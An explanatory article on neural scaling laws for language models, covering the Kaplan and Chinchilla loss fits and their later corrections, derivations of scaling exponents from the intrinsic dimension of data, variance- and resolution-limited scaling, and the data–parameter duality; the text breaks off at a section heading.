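# Derivations of neural scaling exponents and what they say about skills

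## Loss, scaling exponents and skills

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to the resources used to train it: the number of adjustable parameters, the amount of data, or the total computation. Over wide ranges, the error falls as a power law, so each tenfold increase in a resource cuts the error by the same percentage. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured this pattern for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude.

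Researchers measured the loss curve before they had theories to explain it. Several theories now derive its steepness from properties of the training data or from the design of the network, but they conflict with one another. Even a correct theory would not be enough for people who build or regulate these systems, because they mostly want to know what a larger system will be able to do, and the curve describes average error.

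### Next-token loss

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss, measured in nats, is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of 1/2, and 4.61 for a probability of 1/100. The test loss is the average loss over text that the model did not train on.

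Some researchers report perplexity instead of loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls for AI developers to compare their models by perplexity. He argues that most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. For a file that records tosses of a fair coin, the best possible forecast assigns probability 1/2 to heads and 1/2 to tails, which gives an average loss of 0.693 nats per toss however large the model. A model that always assigns 0.6 to heads and 0.4 to tails averages about 0.714 nats. The gap of about 0.02 is the reducible loss, the only part that more parameters or data can remove.

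### Exponents and coefficients

Kaplan's team trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out of the count the tables that turn tokens into numbers. When data were plentiful, the loss followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c about 8.8 × 10^13,

where N is the number of parameters. Multiplied out, this is roughly 11.5 × N^-0.076. A model with 100 million parameters should then have a loss of 2.83 nats and one with a billion parameters a loss of 2.38. The ratio is 10^-0.076, or 0.84, so the tenfold larger model has a loss about 16% lower. Doubling the parameters buys 5%. Halving the loss would take some 9,000 times as many parameters, if the formula held that far. The same study found an exponent of 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute.

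The power, 0.076, is the scaling exponent, and the constant in front, 11.5, is the coefficient. When both axes are logarithmic, the power law is a straight line; the exponent sets its slope and the coefficient its height. Kaplan and colleagues point out that N_c has no "fundamental meaning" because it depends on the vocabulary and how text is tokenized. But when they tested the same models on books, Wikipedia and other web text, they found nearly the same exponent, with a roughly constant offset in the loss.

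That robustness gives theorists good reason to study exponents, but coefficients matter too. With an exponent as small as 0.076, reducing the coefficient by 10% lowers the loss as much as quadrupling the parameters. Liu and Gore (2026) go further in *Neural Scaling Universality*, arguing that generic mechanisms fix the exponents, so data and architecture change only the coefficients.

### The floor and the Chinchilla form

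The 2020 formula sends the loss to zero as N grows, which the coin example rules out, and its authors said the curve would have to flatten. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor into the equation. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

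where D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, the entropy of the text itself. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the penalty for stopping after a finite number of steps on a finite sample. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The formula goes by the name of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team trained to test its conclusions.

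The exponents 0.34 and 0.076 describe different quantities. The older one, 0.076, is the slope of the whole loss, including the floor, while the newer one, 0.34, is the slope of the reducible part alone. With unlimited data, the Chinchilla formula gives a slope for the whole loss of about 0.11 at 100 million parameters and 0.06 at a billion, and 0.076 lies between these values. The match is loose, since the two teams used different text and counted parameters differently, but it shows that a theory has to specify which loss its exponent describes.

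The measured exponent also depends on which parameters are counted. The 2020 study concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann's team found about 0.50. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) uses the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves for models as small as those of 2020, excludes embedding parameters, and recovers a value close to 0.73. Much of the disagreement therefore came from fitting a power law to a small part of a curve that is not quite a power law when embedding parameters are excluded.

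Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the Chinchilla loss equation to 240 runs, reading the losses from the colours of the dots in a published chart. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original optimizer had stopped too early because the Chinchilla team averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, as its members later confirmed. The team also rounded a fitted exponent of 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The corrected fit implies an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for Chinchilla, whereas the original fit implied about 70.

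The data term remains uncertain even in the corrected fit. The standard error on its coefficient, B, is 1293, more than half of B itself. Each exponent has a standard error of only 0.02, but that applies to one fitting method and one selection of runs. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits the 217 runs that used less than 10^21 arithmetic operations and finds a data exponent of 0.459 when it measures errors on the loss, or 0.443 when it measures them on the logarithm of the loss.

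| Fit | Floor E (nats) | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues (whole loss) | none | 0.076 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 1.89 to 1.91 | 0.351 to 0.352 | 0.443 to 0.459 |

The parameter exponent barely changes across the last three rows. The data exponent ranges from 0.28 to 0.46 on largely the same training runs, so someone whose theory predicts a value in that range can cite a published fit that agrees with it. The equation is still widely used, but it extrapolates badly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits it to the smaller of the original runs and finds that its forecasts for larger ones get worse as the gap in compute grows.

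### What a derivation of an exponent is

Fitting an exponent means choosing the value that makes a formula match measured losses. Deriving one means calculating it from stated assumptions about the data and the model, without using the loss curve. These assumptions may include measurements of other quantities, often the data's covariance spectrum.

Consider the brightness of three pixels across many photographs. Pixels 1 and 2 are neighbours. Each has variance 2, and since they tend to brighten together, their covariance is 1. Pixel 3 is far away, varies independently of the others and has variance 0.5. The covariance matrix collects these numbers:

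| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pixel 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

We can replace the first two pixels with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. These have variances 3 and 1 and are uncorrelated. The list 3, 1, 0.5 is the covariance spectrum (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix). The best single number to keep per photograph is the sum, which accounts for two thirds of the total variance of 4.5.

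Real data have far longer spectra. Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, computed the spectra of small colour photographs with 3,072 input values each and of Wikipedia text with 768 numbers per token. In both, from about the tenth direction on, the variance of the i-th direction falls roughly as 1/i^(1+α). There is no sudden drop in variance after which the remaining directions are plainly noise, so capturing more of them always helps a little.

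A toy derivation assumes that the i-th direction has variance 1/i^(1+α), that a model with N parameters captures the N largest directions perfectly and misses the rest, and that the loss is the variance it misses. The missed terms add up to approximately N^-α/α, so the scaling exponent is α, which depends only on the data. If α were 0.3, a model ten times larger would have about half the loss.

That derivation depends mostly on its middle assumption, which is not credible for a real network. It also uses the wrong loss for language models. Missed variance is a squared error, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) warns that explanations built for squared error are hard to carry over to the next-token loss of language models.

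How a network's parameters translate into captured directions depends on its features, the quantities it computes from the input on the way to an answer. In a random-feature model, the weights that compute the features keep their random starting values and training adjusts only the final layer, which adds the features up. This makes the mathematics tractable. Ordinary networks also change the features themselves to suit the data, a process called feature learning. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists the role of feature learning in scaling laws as an open question, because what a language model learns early makes more complicated things learnable later, while existing explanations treat the data as "flat".

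A sound derivation can also predict the wrong exponent. Hoffmann's team compared its fit with general results on two-layer networks and on stochastic optimization, which suggest an exponent of 1/2 for both parameters and data. The measured values were clearly lower. Those general results don't consider the structure of text, whereas most later theories focus on the structure of the data. One of them would attribute a value as small as 0.076 to a high intrinsic dimension. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write that no earlier theory could predict the exponents of a modern language model trained on natural text. Their theory predicts the data exponent from two measured statistics of the text, with no free parameters.

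### Skills, and what to ask of a theory

Here, a skill is the ability to do one specified kind of task, measured on that task. For example, adding two three-digit integers, scored by the share of exact answers, is a skill, but "arithmetic" is too vague to count. Anwar and colleagues formalize this by saying that a model has a capability over a stated domain of inputs when its outputs on those inputs approximate the desired function. The choice of domain matters because researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether models can reason about other people's beliefs, depending on which examples they tried.

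Models with similar pretraining loss can differ in skill. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good answers. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, still considers loss a useful predictor of a model's strength after pretraining. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he stresses that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all.

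Three questions therefore need separate answers from any theory of scaling.

A scaling exponent describes how fast the average loss falls as one resource increases. It does not describe progress by calendar date, because data, methods and compute all change together over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of successive OpenAI models on held-out code fell by about 0.022 nats a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year since, a change that no single scaling exponent describes.

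Average test loss is a poor guide to the order in which skills appear and the scale at which they do. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 99%. The model has acquired a skill, but its test loss has dropped by only 0.0005 nats. In the 2020 experiments, retraining the same network from a different random start shifted the loss by about 0.02 nats, some forty times as much.

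A theory could correctly predict the order in which models learn skills without giving any way to find out what those skills are. For example, it could predict that the thousandth most common skill in the data arrives at a billion parameters, but give no way to tell whether that skill is long division or writing working malware.

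## Exponents from the dimension of the data

If only the direction of a weather vane and the brightness of the sky vary across thousands of photographs, two numbers are enough to describe each photograph, even if each has 3,072 input values. The photographs lie on a curved two-dimensional surface, called a manifold, inside a space of 3,072 dimensions. The number of independent directions along the manifold, here 2, is its intrinsic dimension, d. The covariance spectrum measures variance along straight lines only, so a curved manifold of low dimension can still have a long spectrum.

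In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that the dimension of the data manifold, d, sets the scaling exponent for model size. In their theory, a trained network maps its inputs onto a manifold that keeps only what matters for the task, and a larger network divides this manifold into finer pieces. For a language model, the manifold would contain only the features of a passage that help predict the next token.

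### The derivation

Suppose a network has to learn a function f whose inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Cut the cube into N equal cells of side s. Each cell has volume s^d and together they fill the cube, so

N × s^d = 1, and therefore s = N^(-1/d).

The crudest model stores one constant value per cell. If the steepness of f is bounded, the error within a cell is at most proportional to s, so the squared error is at most proportional to s^2. The loss then falls as N^(-2/d).

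A model that fits a sloping plane in each cell does better. Over a short distance, a smooth function equals its starting value, plus its slope times the distance, plus a remainder that grows with the square of the distance. The plane matches the value and the slope and misses only the remainder, so the error is proportional to s^2 and the squared error to s^4:

L ∝ s^4 = N^(-4/d), so α = 4/d.

For example, suppose the curve f(x) = x^2 between 0 and 1 is replaced with 10 equal-width straight segments that join points on it. The largest gap between the curve and the segments is 0.0025. Doubling the number of segments to 20 cuts that gap to a quarter and the mean squared error to a sixteenth. In ten dimensions, the same sixteenfold reduction in error requires halving the side of every cell, which takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many pieces, so the exponent is 0.4.

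This argument extends to neural networks in two steps. First, many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged, so they compute piecewise linear functions. Second, Sharma and Kaplan use the number of parameters as the number of cells, because a network can have far more linear pieces than parameters but training cannot adjust them all independently. They call the theory conjectural. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) derives a bound in which N counts only the parameters in use.

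When a model's probabilities are close to the true ones, its next-token loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by an amount approximately quadratic in the errors. This excess, the reducible loss, therefore scales like a squared error, with exponent 4/d.

The theory also explains why power laws hold over such a wide range of model sizes. At d = 53, increasing the parameters 100,000-fold shrinks the side of each cell by only about 20%, so a network would need an enormous number of parameters to resolve all the detail.

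### Why 4/d is a lower limit

The cube argument gives the largest loss that a well-fitted model should have, and the actual loss may be much smaller. If f is a plane, one piece fits it perfectly in any number of dimensions. If f depends on only two of ten inputs, only those two need to be divided finely. The prediction is therefore α ≥ 4/d, with equality when f is generic, meaning it bends in all d directions and has no structure for the network to use.

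This makes the theory hard to refute, because only a measured d clearly below 4/α would count against it. A d far above 4/α is consistent with the theory, since f might be simpler than a generic function.

The 4 in α = 4/d depends on how smooth f is. Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, proved bounds for transformers, the architecture of most language models. Assuming only that f has a maximum steepness, they get exponents of 2/d for model size and 2/(2 + d) for data. With the 2020 exponent of 0.076, α = 4/d implies a dimension of 53 and α = 2/d implies 26. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) applies 2/d to the Chinchilla results and gets a dimension of about 5.7.

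The derivation concerns the reducible loss, so the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 is a better comparison, and 4/0.34 is about 12. Sharma and Kaplan used 0.076, the slope of the whole loss, two years before the Chinchilla fit existed. The choice of exponent largely determines whether later measurements of text support the theory.

### Measuring the dimension

The formula can predict the exponent only if d is measured independently. To measure it, Sharma and Kaplan mostly used TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours". They ran many inputs through a trained network and recorded the activations (the outputs of the units) in its last hidden layer, so that each input gave one point in a high-dimensional space.

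For each point, let r1 and r2 be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. A ball of radius r2 around the point contains one other point, the nearest neighbour. If the data are spread evenly over this ball, that neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The ratio r2/r1 exceeds μ when the neighbour is inside a smaller ball of radius r2/μ. This smaller ball has a fraction μ^-d of the volume, so the probability that r2/r1 exceeds μ is μ^-d.

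On a line, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest. On a plane, a quarter do, and in ten dimensions, about one in a thousand do. TwoNN computes the ratio of these two distances for every point and finds the dimension d that best fits the ratios.

In high dimensions the ratios get close to 1. Their median is 1.07 at d = 10 and 1.007 at d = 100, so slight unevenness in the data can make the estimate inaccurate. Sharma and Kaplan tested the method on artificial data of known dimension and found that its estimates were fairly accurate up to about 20 dimensions and usually too low above that.

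### Tests where the dimension is known

Sharma and Kaplan used synthetic data for their main test. A "teacher" network with fixed random weights computed a function of 2 to 19 inputs, and "student" networks of many sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited random examples. For each number of inputs, Sharma and Kaplan fitted α across the students and measured d from the students' activations. They found that 4/α was almost equal to d with both squared error and cross-entropy. When they changed the loss to the p-th power of the error, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, which matches the cube argument.

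The agreement is weaker for the true number of inputs. It rose by about 5.5 for each unit increase in 1/α, whereas the theory predicts 4. Sharma and Kaplan suspected that random teachers were too simple, so they generated 5,000 and kept the most nonlinear ones, which brought the figure down to 4.6. The estimator may account for the rest of the gap. Sharma and Kaplan concede that its errors might happen to favour the theory.

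Particle physics provides a test in which the dimension is already known. Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, trained networks to predict squared amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. With n outgoing particles, the laws of physics leave 3n - 4 independent variables. TwoNN recovered this number well in most of the trained networks, with some deviation at the highest dimensions. The paper mainly studies the exponent for data. The same limit of 4/d applies to this exponent because D training points scattered over a manifold are about D^(-1/d) apart.

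| Outgoing particles | d | 4/d | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and Z bosons | 2 | 2.00 | 1.59 to 1.74 |
| Z boson, 1 gluon | 2 | 2.00 | 1.96 to 2.24 |
| Z boson, 2 gluons | 5 | 0.80 | 1.28 to 1.32 |
| Z boson, 3 gluons | 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 to 1.03 |
| Z boson, 4 gluons | 11 | 0.36 | 0.77 to 0.79 |

The exponent falls as the dimension rises, which is the theory's main prediction. But at d = 8 and 11 it is about twice the supposed lower limit of 4/d, so 4/d is a poor estimate even when d is known. For one process, a forecast from 4/d overstated the data needed for a target precision by a factor of 30. In the W and Z case, the exponent is below the limit. Bahl and colleagues suggest that this is due to sharp peaks in the amplitude, since a plane fits badly near a peak.

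### Images and text

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Sharma and Kaplan found that 4/α matched d well for simple image networks. But the theory assumes unlimited data, and even their smallest networks did better on the training images than on new ones. Other researchers, using stronger networks, had found an exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8, which also fit this relation. However, that exponent was for the error rate, and the two numbers came from separate studies.

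The theory fit language less closely. For the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, Sharma and Kaplan took the activations at the last token of 10,000 different texts and measured a dimension of at least 90. With α = 0.076, 4/α is about 53, so the inequality holds, but the two sides are far apart. The first attention layer gave a dimension of 50 to 80, which is consistent with 53, but they did not use this result because early layers do not yet represent the model's prediction. When they used all 1,024 tokens from a single passage instead, the dimension was about 7.

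A range from 7 to 90 within one model suggests that the estimate depends heavily on which points go into it. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, show one way this happens. They assembled sets of 10,000 Wikipedia extracts, each ending in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns in each set. With 25 nouns and 400 extracts each, a point's 128 nearest neighbours are mostly the same noun in other contexts, so an estimator that uses those neighbours measures how much context alters a word. With 1,000 nouns and 10 extracts each, most of the neighbours have to be other nouns, so the estimator measures how the vocabulary is laid out. In all eight models tested, the switch between the two happened where simple counting predicted. Nouns also seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions, but the order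 reversed when Osman and colleagues equalized the number of distinct words and how often each appeared.

Most newer estimates for text are well below 90. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) found dimensions on the order of 10 in five models with 4,096 activations per layer. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports dimensions mostly between 5 and 38, regardless of model size. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) reports about 20 to 25.

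If the true dimension of the data is 20, the theory requires an exponent of at least 0.2. The Kaplan exponent of 0.076 is below this bound and the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 is above it, so the same dimension refutes or supports the theory depending on whether the loss includes the floor.

Havrilla and Liao made the most direct attempt to predict a language model's exponent from d. They trained 125-million-parameter models on web text, database code and simple children's stories, estimated d for each dataset (about 16 for the web text), and compared 2/(2 + d) with the measured data exponent. The predictions came within 0.02, but all three measured exponents lay between 0.10 and 0.15, so a constant guess of 0.125 would have missed by at most 0.025. The theory correctly predicted that the children's stories would have the largest exponent. It did less well on model size. For GPT-2, a dimension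 of 16 gives 2/d = 0.13, but the measured exponent was 0.076. Havrilla and Liao too fitted the whole loss, without a floor.

Their two formulas also imply that the data exponent should equal α/(1 + α), where α is the parameter exponent, whatever the dimension of the data. The original Chinchilla fit comes fairly close, with 0.25 predicted and 0.28 measured. The corrected fit of 2024 does not, because the relation requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent, and in this fit the data exponent is 0.366 and the parameter exponent is 0.348.

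It is also unclear whether d is a property of the data. Cheng and colleagues found that the measured dimension grows as a model trains. If researchers have to train a network before they can measure d, they are not deriving the exponent from the text alone.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that the layers of an ordinary network cannot raise the true dimension of the data. Yet estimates routinely rise through the early layers, so the estimators must be measuring something else, which the paper suggests is how evenly the variance spreads over different directions. For language models, the true dimension is zero under the standard definitions, because token sequences are separate points. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) likewise concludes that the manifold explanation appears not to apply to token sequences.

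Separate data points can still be treated as a d-dimensional whole, much as a beach is made of separate grains but is a surface for most purposes. The cube argument only requires the data to look d-dimensional at the distances that a network of realistic size can resolve. However, the theory then has to specify those distances, and for text the estimated dimension changes with the distance.

### Tasks that split into parts

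In an experiment that bears directly on skills, Sharma and Kaplan trained students separately on two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. Students of the three-input teacher gave 4/α = 3.3, with a measured dimension of 2.98. Students of the six-input teacher gave 4/α = 4.9, with a measured dimension of 5.31. Sharma and Kaplan then built a combined teacher that took all nine inputs and added the two teachers' outputs.

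The measured dimension of the combined task was roughly the sum of the two dimensions, as expected from geometry. But 4/α stayed near its value for the six-input teacher alone, whereas it would have been above 8 if the exponent depended on the total dimension. A student can use a separate part to fit each teacher and add the results at the end, so it never has to divide up a nine-dimensional space.

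With ideal dimensions of 3 and 6, and half of the student's parameters for each part, the loss is

L = A × N^(-4/3) + B × N^(-2/3).

If the two terms start out equal and the student becomes 1,000 times larger, the easier term falls by a factor of 10,000 and the harder one by a factor of 100, which leaves the easier part with 1% of the remaining loss. From then on, the curve has the slope of the harder part. The student has improved far more on the easier part, but the exponent doesn't reflect this. The exponent at large sizes would be the same if the easier part improved only as 1/N or started from a much lower error. The difference would show only if the easier part stopped improving altogether, because the curve would then eventually flatten.

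The exponent also doesn't depend on how many tasks a network learns. When Sharma and Kaplan added together two, and then three, teachers with three inputs each, 4/α stayed close to 3, as it was for a single teacher.

### Smoothness and skills

Because f changes gradually from one input to the next, dividing the manifold more finely improves predictions a little in every region. Predictions in a region never go from useless to correct at a particular model size. The theory therefore excludes, by assumption, abilities that appear abruptly.

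The cube argument does not account for the sudden improvement when a model learns a procedure such as carrying digits in addition. The first digit of 4,999 + 5,000 is 9, and the first digit of 5,000 + 5,000 is 1. Neighbouring sums can need entirely different next tokens, so a model that interpolates between known examples will keep making mistakes, while one that learns to carry gets nearly all sums right at once. Jumps in f also change the exponent. If the cells are equal in size, the fraction of them that a jump cuts through is proportional to s, and the error in those cells does not shrink, so the loss falls only as N^(-1/d). *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) allows for discrete steps by dividing the data into separate clusters, each with its own manifold.

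For smooth tasks, the theory implies that parts of lower dimension should improve sooner, other things being equal. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes about 32 times as many parameters on a part of dimension 3 and 1,000 times as many on a part of dimension 6. To forecast this order for a language model, a researcher would need to know how the model divides up its work and the dimension and coefficient of each part, none of which can be determined from the exponent of the average loss.

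The theory cannot identify the skills themselves, because a dimension counts directions but does not describe what varies along them. For example, two random teachers with six inputs compute different functions but have about the same exponent. Measurements on language models also support this. In *The Geometry of Thought*, the estimated dimension stayed at 20 to 25 in every condition, although larger models reorganized their reasoning in some domains and not in others. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* compared dimension with accuracy on particular tasks and found only a weak tendency for better models to have lower dimensions.

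## Variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling

The cube argument assumes unlimited data, but in practice the model and the dataset are both finite, and either can hold back the loss. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, a team that included Sharma and Kaplan, worked out what happens when one resource is scarce and the other plentiful. There are four cases:

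| | Adding data | Adding parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Data scarce, parameters plentiful | Resolution-limited: exponent depends on the data | Variance-limited: exponent 1 in the network's width |
| Parameters scarce, data plentiful | Variance-limited: exponent 1 | Resolution-limited: exponent depends on the data |

Adding more of the scarce resource lets the model resolve finer detail, while adding more of the plentiful one only reduces random variation between training runs. As the plentiful resource grows, the loss approaches a floor set by the scarce one, and its distance from that floor shrinks with an exponent of 1.

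Bahri and colleagues described these as four regimes. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan object in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) that variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling are not different regimes, because both are present in every network. Each row of the table describes one situation, in which both exponents hold at the same time.

### Why the plentiful resource gives an exponent of 1

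Suppose a model has to predict numbers with mean μ and variance σ^2, but can only output a constant. With unlimited data it would output μ and have a mean squared error of σ^2. With D examples it outputs their average, which typically misses μ by σ/√D, so its expected squared error is σ^2 + σ^2/D. The excess error falls as 1/D regardless of how the numbers are distributed.

The average loss on a random training set of D examples differs from the true average loss by a random amount of order 1/√D. If the outcome of training depends smoothly on the data, the test loss can be expanded in powers of that amount. The first-order term averages to zero because upward and downward deviations cancel, which leaves the squared term, proportional to 1/D, as the largest correction. The task affects the coefficient of this term and the loss approached as D grows, but not the exponent. The argument fails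 if a tiny change in the data can greatly change the result of training. Bahri and colleagues also do not prove it for training on small random batches, which is the usual method.

For width (the number of units in each layer), the randomness comes from the initial weights. In a very wide network, this randomness averages out, and the network trains like a linear model with fixed features. The variance around that model's predictions is proportional to 1/width, so the gap between the loss and its infinite-width value also shrinks as 1/width. Because a deep network's parameter count grows as the square of its width, the exponent in terms of parameters is 1/2, compared with 1 for a linear model with one parameter per feature.

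Bahri and colleagues tested the data prediction on networks with about 1,000 parameters and far larger datasets. To test the width prediction, they trained networks of 64 to 11,585 units per layer on 100 examples, subtracted the infinite-width loss and averaged over 50 random starts. The exponents were close to 1 in both tests, across several datasets, architectures and loss functions.

Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, could not reproduce the exponent of 1. Using three image benchmarks, they widened networks trained on a small dataset and, separately, enlarged the dataset of a small network. They measured an exponent of about 0.5 in both cases, and suggest that different learning rates and starting weights may explain the discrepancy.

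They focused on what happens inside the networks. They computed the neural tangent kernel, a table of how strongly a small training step on one input changes the prediction on another. From it they derived an effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the network is learning. Widening the network raised the effective rank and adding data lowered it, even though the loss curves had similar slopes in both cases. They argue that a small network cannot represent everything in a large dataset and does best by discarding the less useful directions. Wider networks also started with a larger kernel, whereas more data made the kernel grow faster during training. The experiments covered only small models or small datasets, and the effective rank does not measure any particular skill.

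### How the scarce resource gives a data-dependent exponent

A model with enough parameters can fit every training example, so its error on a new input depends on the distance to the nearest example, which shrinks as D^(-1/d). If the function and the model have bounded steepness, the loss falls at least that fast. If the loss is also quadratic in small errors, the exponent becomes 2/d, and an accurate piecewise linear fit raises it to 4/d, as in the cube argument.

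When parameters are the limiting factor, Bahri and colleagues treat a network with N parameters as matching the target function exactly at N points, so the same distances apply. In experiments where student networks learned to imitate random teacher networks with 2 to 9 inputs, the data exponents were close to 4/d. The relation was less clear on five real image datasets.

The same dependence on 1/d can be derived from a spectrum. In a linear model with fixed features, the kernel K(x, x') is the sum over all features of the feature's value at x times its value at x'. Its eigenvalues are essentially the covariance spectrum of the features. How fast they fall depends on how smooth the kernel is and on the dimension of the manifold:

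1. Let the inputs fill a d-dimensional space whose edges wrap around, so that a kernel that depends only on x - x' is a sum of waves.
2. The number of waves with frequency up to n grows as n^d. Counting from the lowest frequency, the i-th wave therefore has a frequency of about i^(1/d).
3. If the kernel is smooth enough to be differentiated t times, a wave of frequency n has a strength of at most about n^-(d+t).
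4. Substituting i^(1/d) for n, the i-th eigenvalue is at most about i^-(1+t/d).

A kernel that is only as smooth as t requires reaches this limit. Its eigenvalues fall as 1/i^(1+α) with α = t/d, so the loss falls with exponent α, by the toy derivation at the start. With t = 2, α is 2 on a line but only 0.2 in ten dimensions, where so many waves have similar frequencies that the eigenvalues fall slowly.

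A finite training set determines the directions only approximately, so the toy derivation is a rough guide. Bahri and colleagues used a method from statistical physics to show that the loss still falls as D^-α. They also built random features from shrunken images of handwritten digits and found that the spectra were close to power laws and the loss exponents roughly matched the prediction.

### Both exponents in one formula

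Atanasov and colleagues derive a formula that shows the two kinds of scaling together. It applies to a linear model whose N features are random mixtures of the input values. If the inputs have the spectrum 1/i^(1+α), the targets are random and there is no noise, then

L ∝ N^-α / (1 - N/D) when N is smaller than D,

L ∝ D^-α / (1 - D/N) when D is smaller than N.

With α = 0.3 and N = 1,000, the loss is 11% above its infinite-data value at 10,000 examples and 1% above it at 100,000. The excess falls about tenfold for ten times the data, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Making the model ten times larger, with data still plentiful, halves the infinite-data loss. The formula diverges near N = D. This peak in the loss is known as double descent, and a suitable penalty on large weights removes it.

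The two best-known formulas for language models differ on this point. Bahri and colleagues note that Kaplan's team relied on the expected 1/D behaviour when choosing a joint formula for N and D. In that formula, the excess loss due to finite data falls as 1/D once data are plentiful, while the data term in the Chinchilla formula falls as 1/D^β throughout, with β well below 1. But D in the Chinchilla fit also measures training length, and the 1/D argument is only about dataset size.

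Even in linear models, the exponent for the plentiful resource is not always 1. Atanasov and colleagues show that if the random weights behind the features vary much more in some directions than in others, the exponent for width can be below 1. In more extreme cases, some random variation remains even at infinite width.

### The duality between data and parameters

The exponent α is the same in both lines of the formula. Bahri and colleagues call this a duality and explain it by a symmetry. In a table with a row for every possible input and a column for every possible feature, collecting a training set selects D rows, and building a model selects N columns. In their linear model, swapping the two selections turns the loss for scarce data into the loss for scarce parameters.

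"Explaining Neural Scaling Laws" checked this by fitting a linear classifier to CIFAR-10, using features from EfficientNet-B5, an image network already trained on other photographs. The curve of loss against the number of features was the same as the curve of loss against the number of examples.

The symmetry between parameters and data depends on the target being random, with equal weight on every feature direction on average. Atanasov and colleagues also solve the case of targets concentrated in the leading directions. For example, if the input spectrum falls as 1/i^1.5, a random target gives an exponent of 0.5 for both parameters and data. If the target's variance along the i-th direction instead falls as 1/i^4, their formulas give 1.5 for parameters and 3 for data.

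The data exponent may stay at 3 over only a short range of dataset sizes. A model's random features add random error, which can dominate even when there are far fewer data points than parameters. In the same example, with a million features, this error starts to dominate at a few hundred data points, up to a constant factor, and the data exponent drops from 3 to 0.5. Averaging the predictions of many models with different random features removes the problem.

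The duality also fails in *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026), whose model has a parameter exponent of a + b + 1 and a data exponent of (a + b + 1)/(a + 1), where a and b are constants of the model. The two exponents are equal only if a is zero.

For language models, the evidence for the duality depends on which fit is used. The corrected Chinchilla exponents for data and parameters are almost equal, as the duality requires, but in the 2026 refit the data exponent is clearly larger.

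### Reading a regime off fitted exponents: MIST

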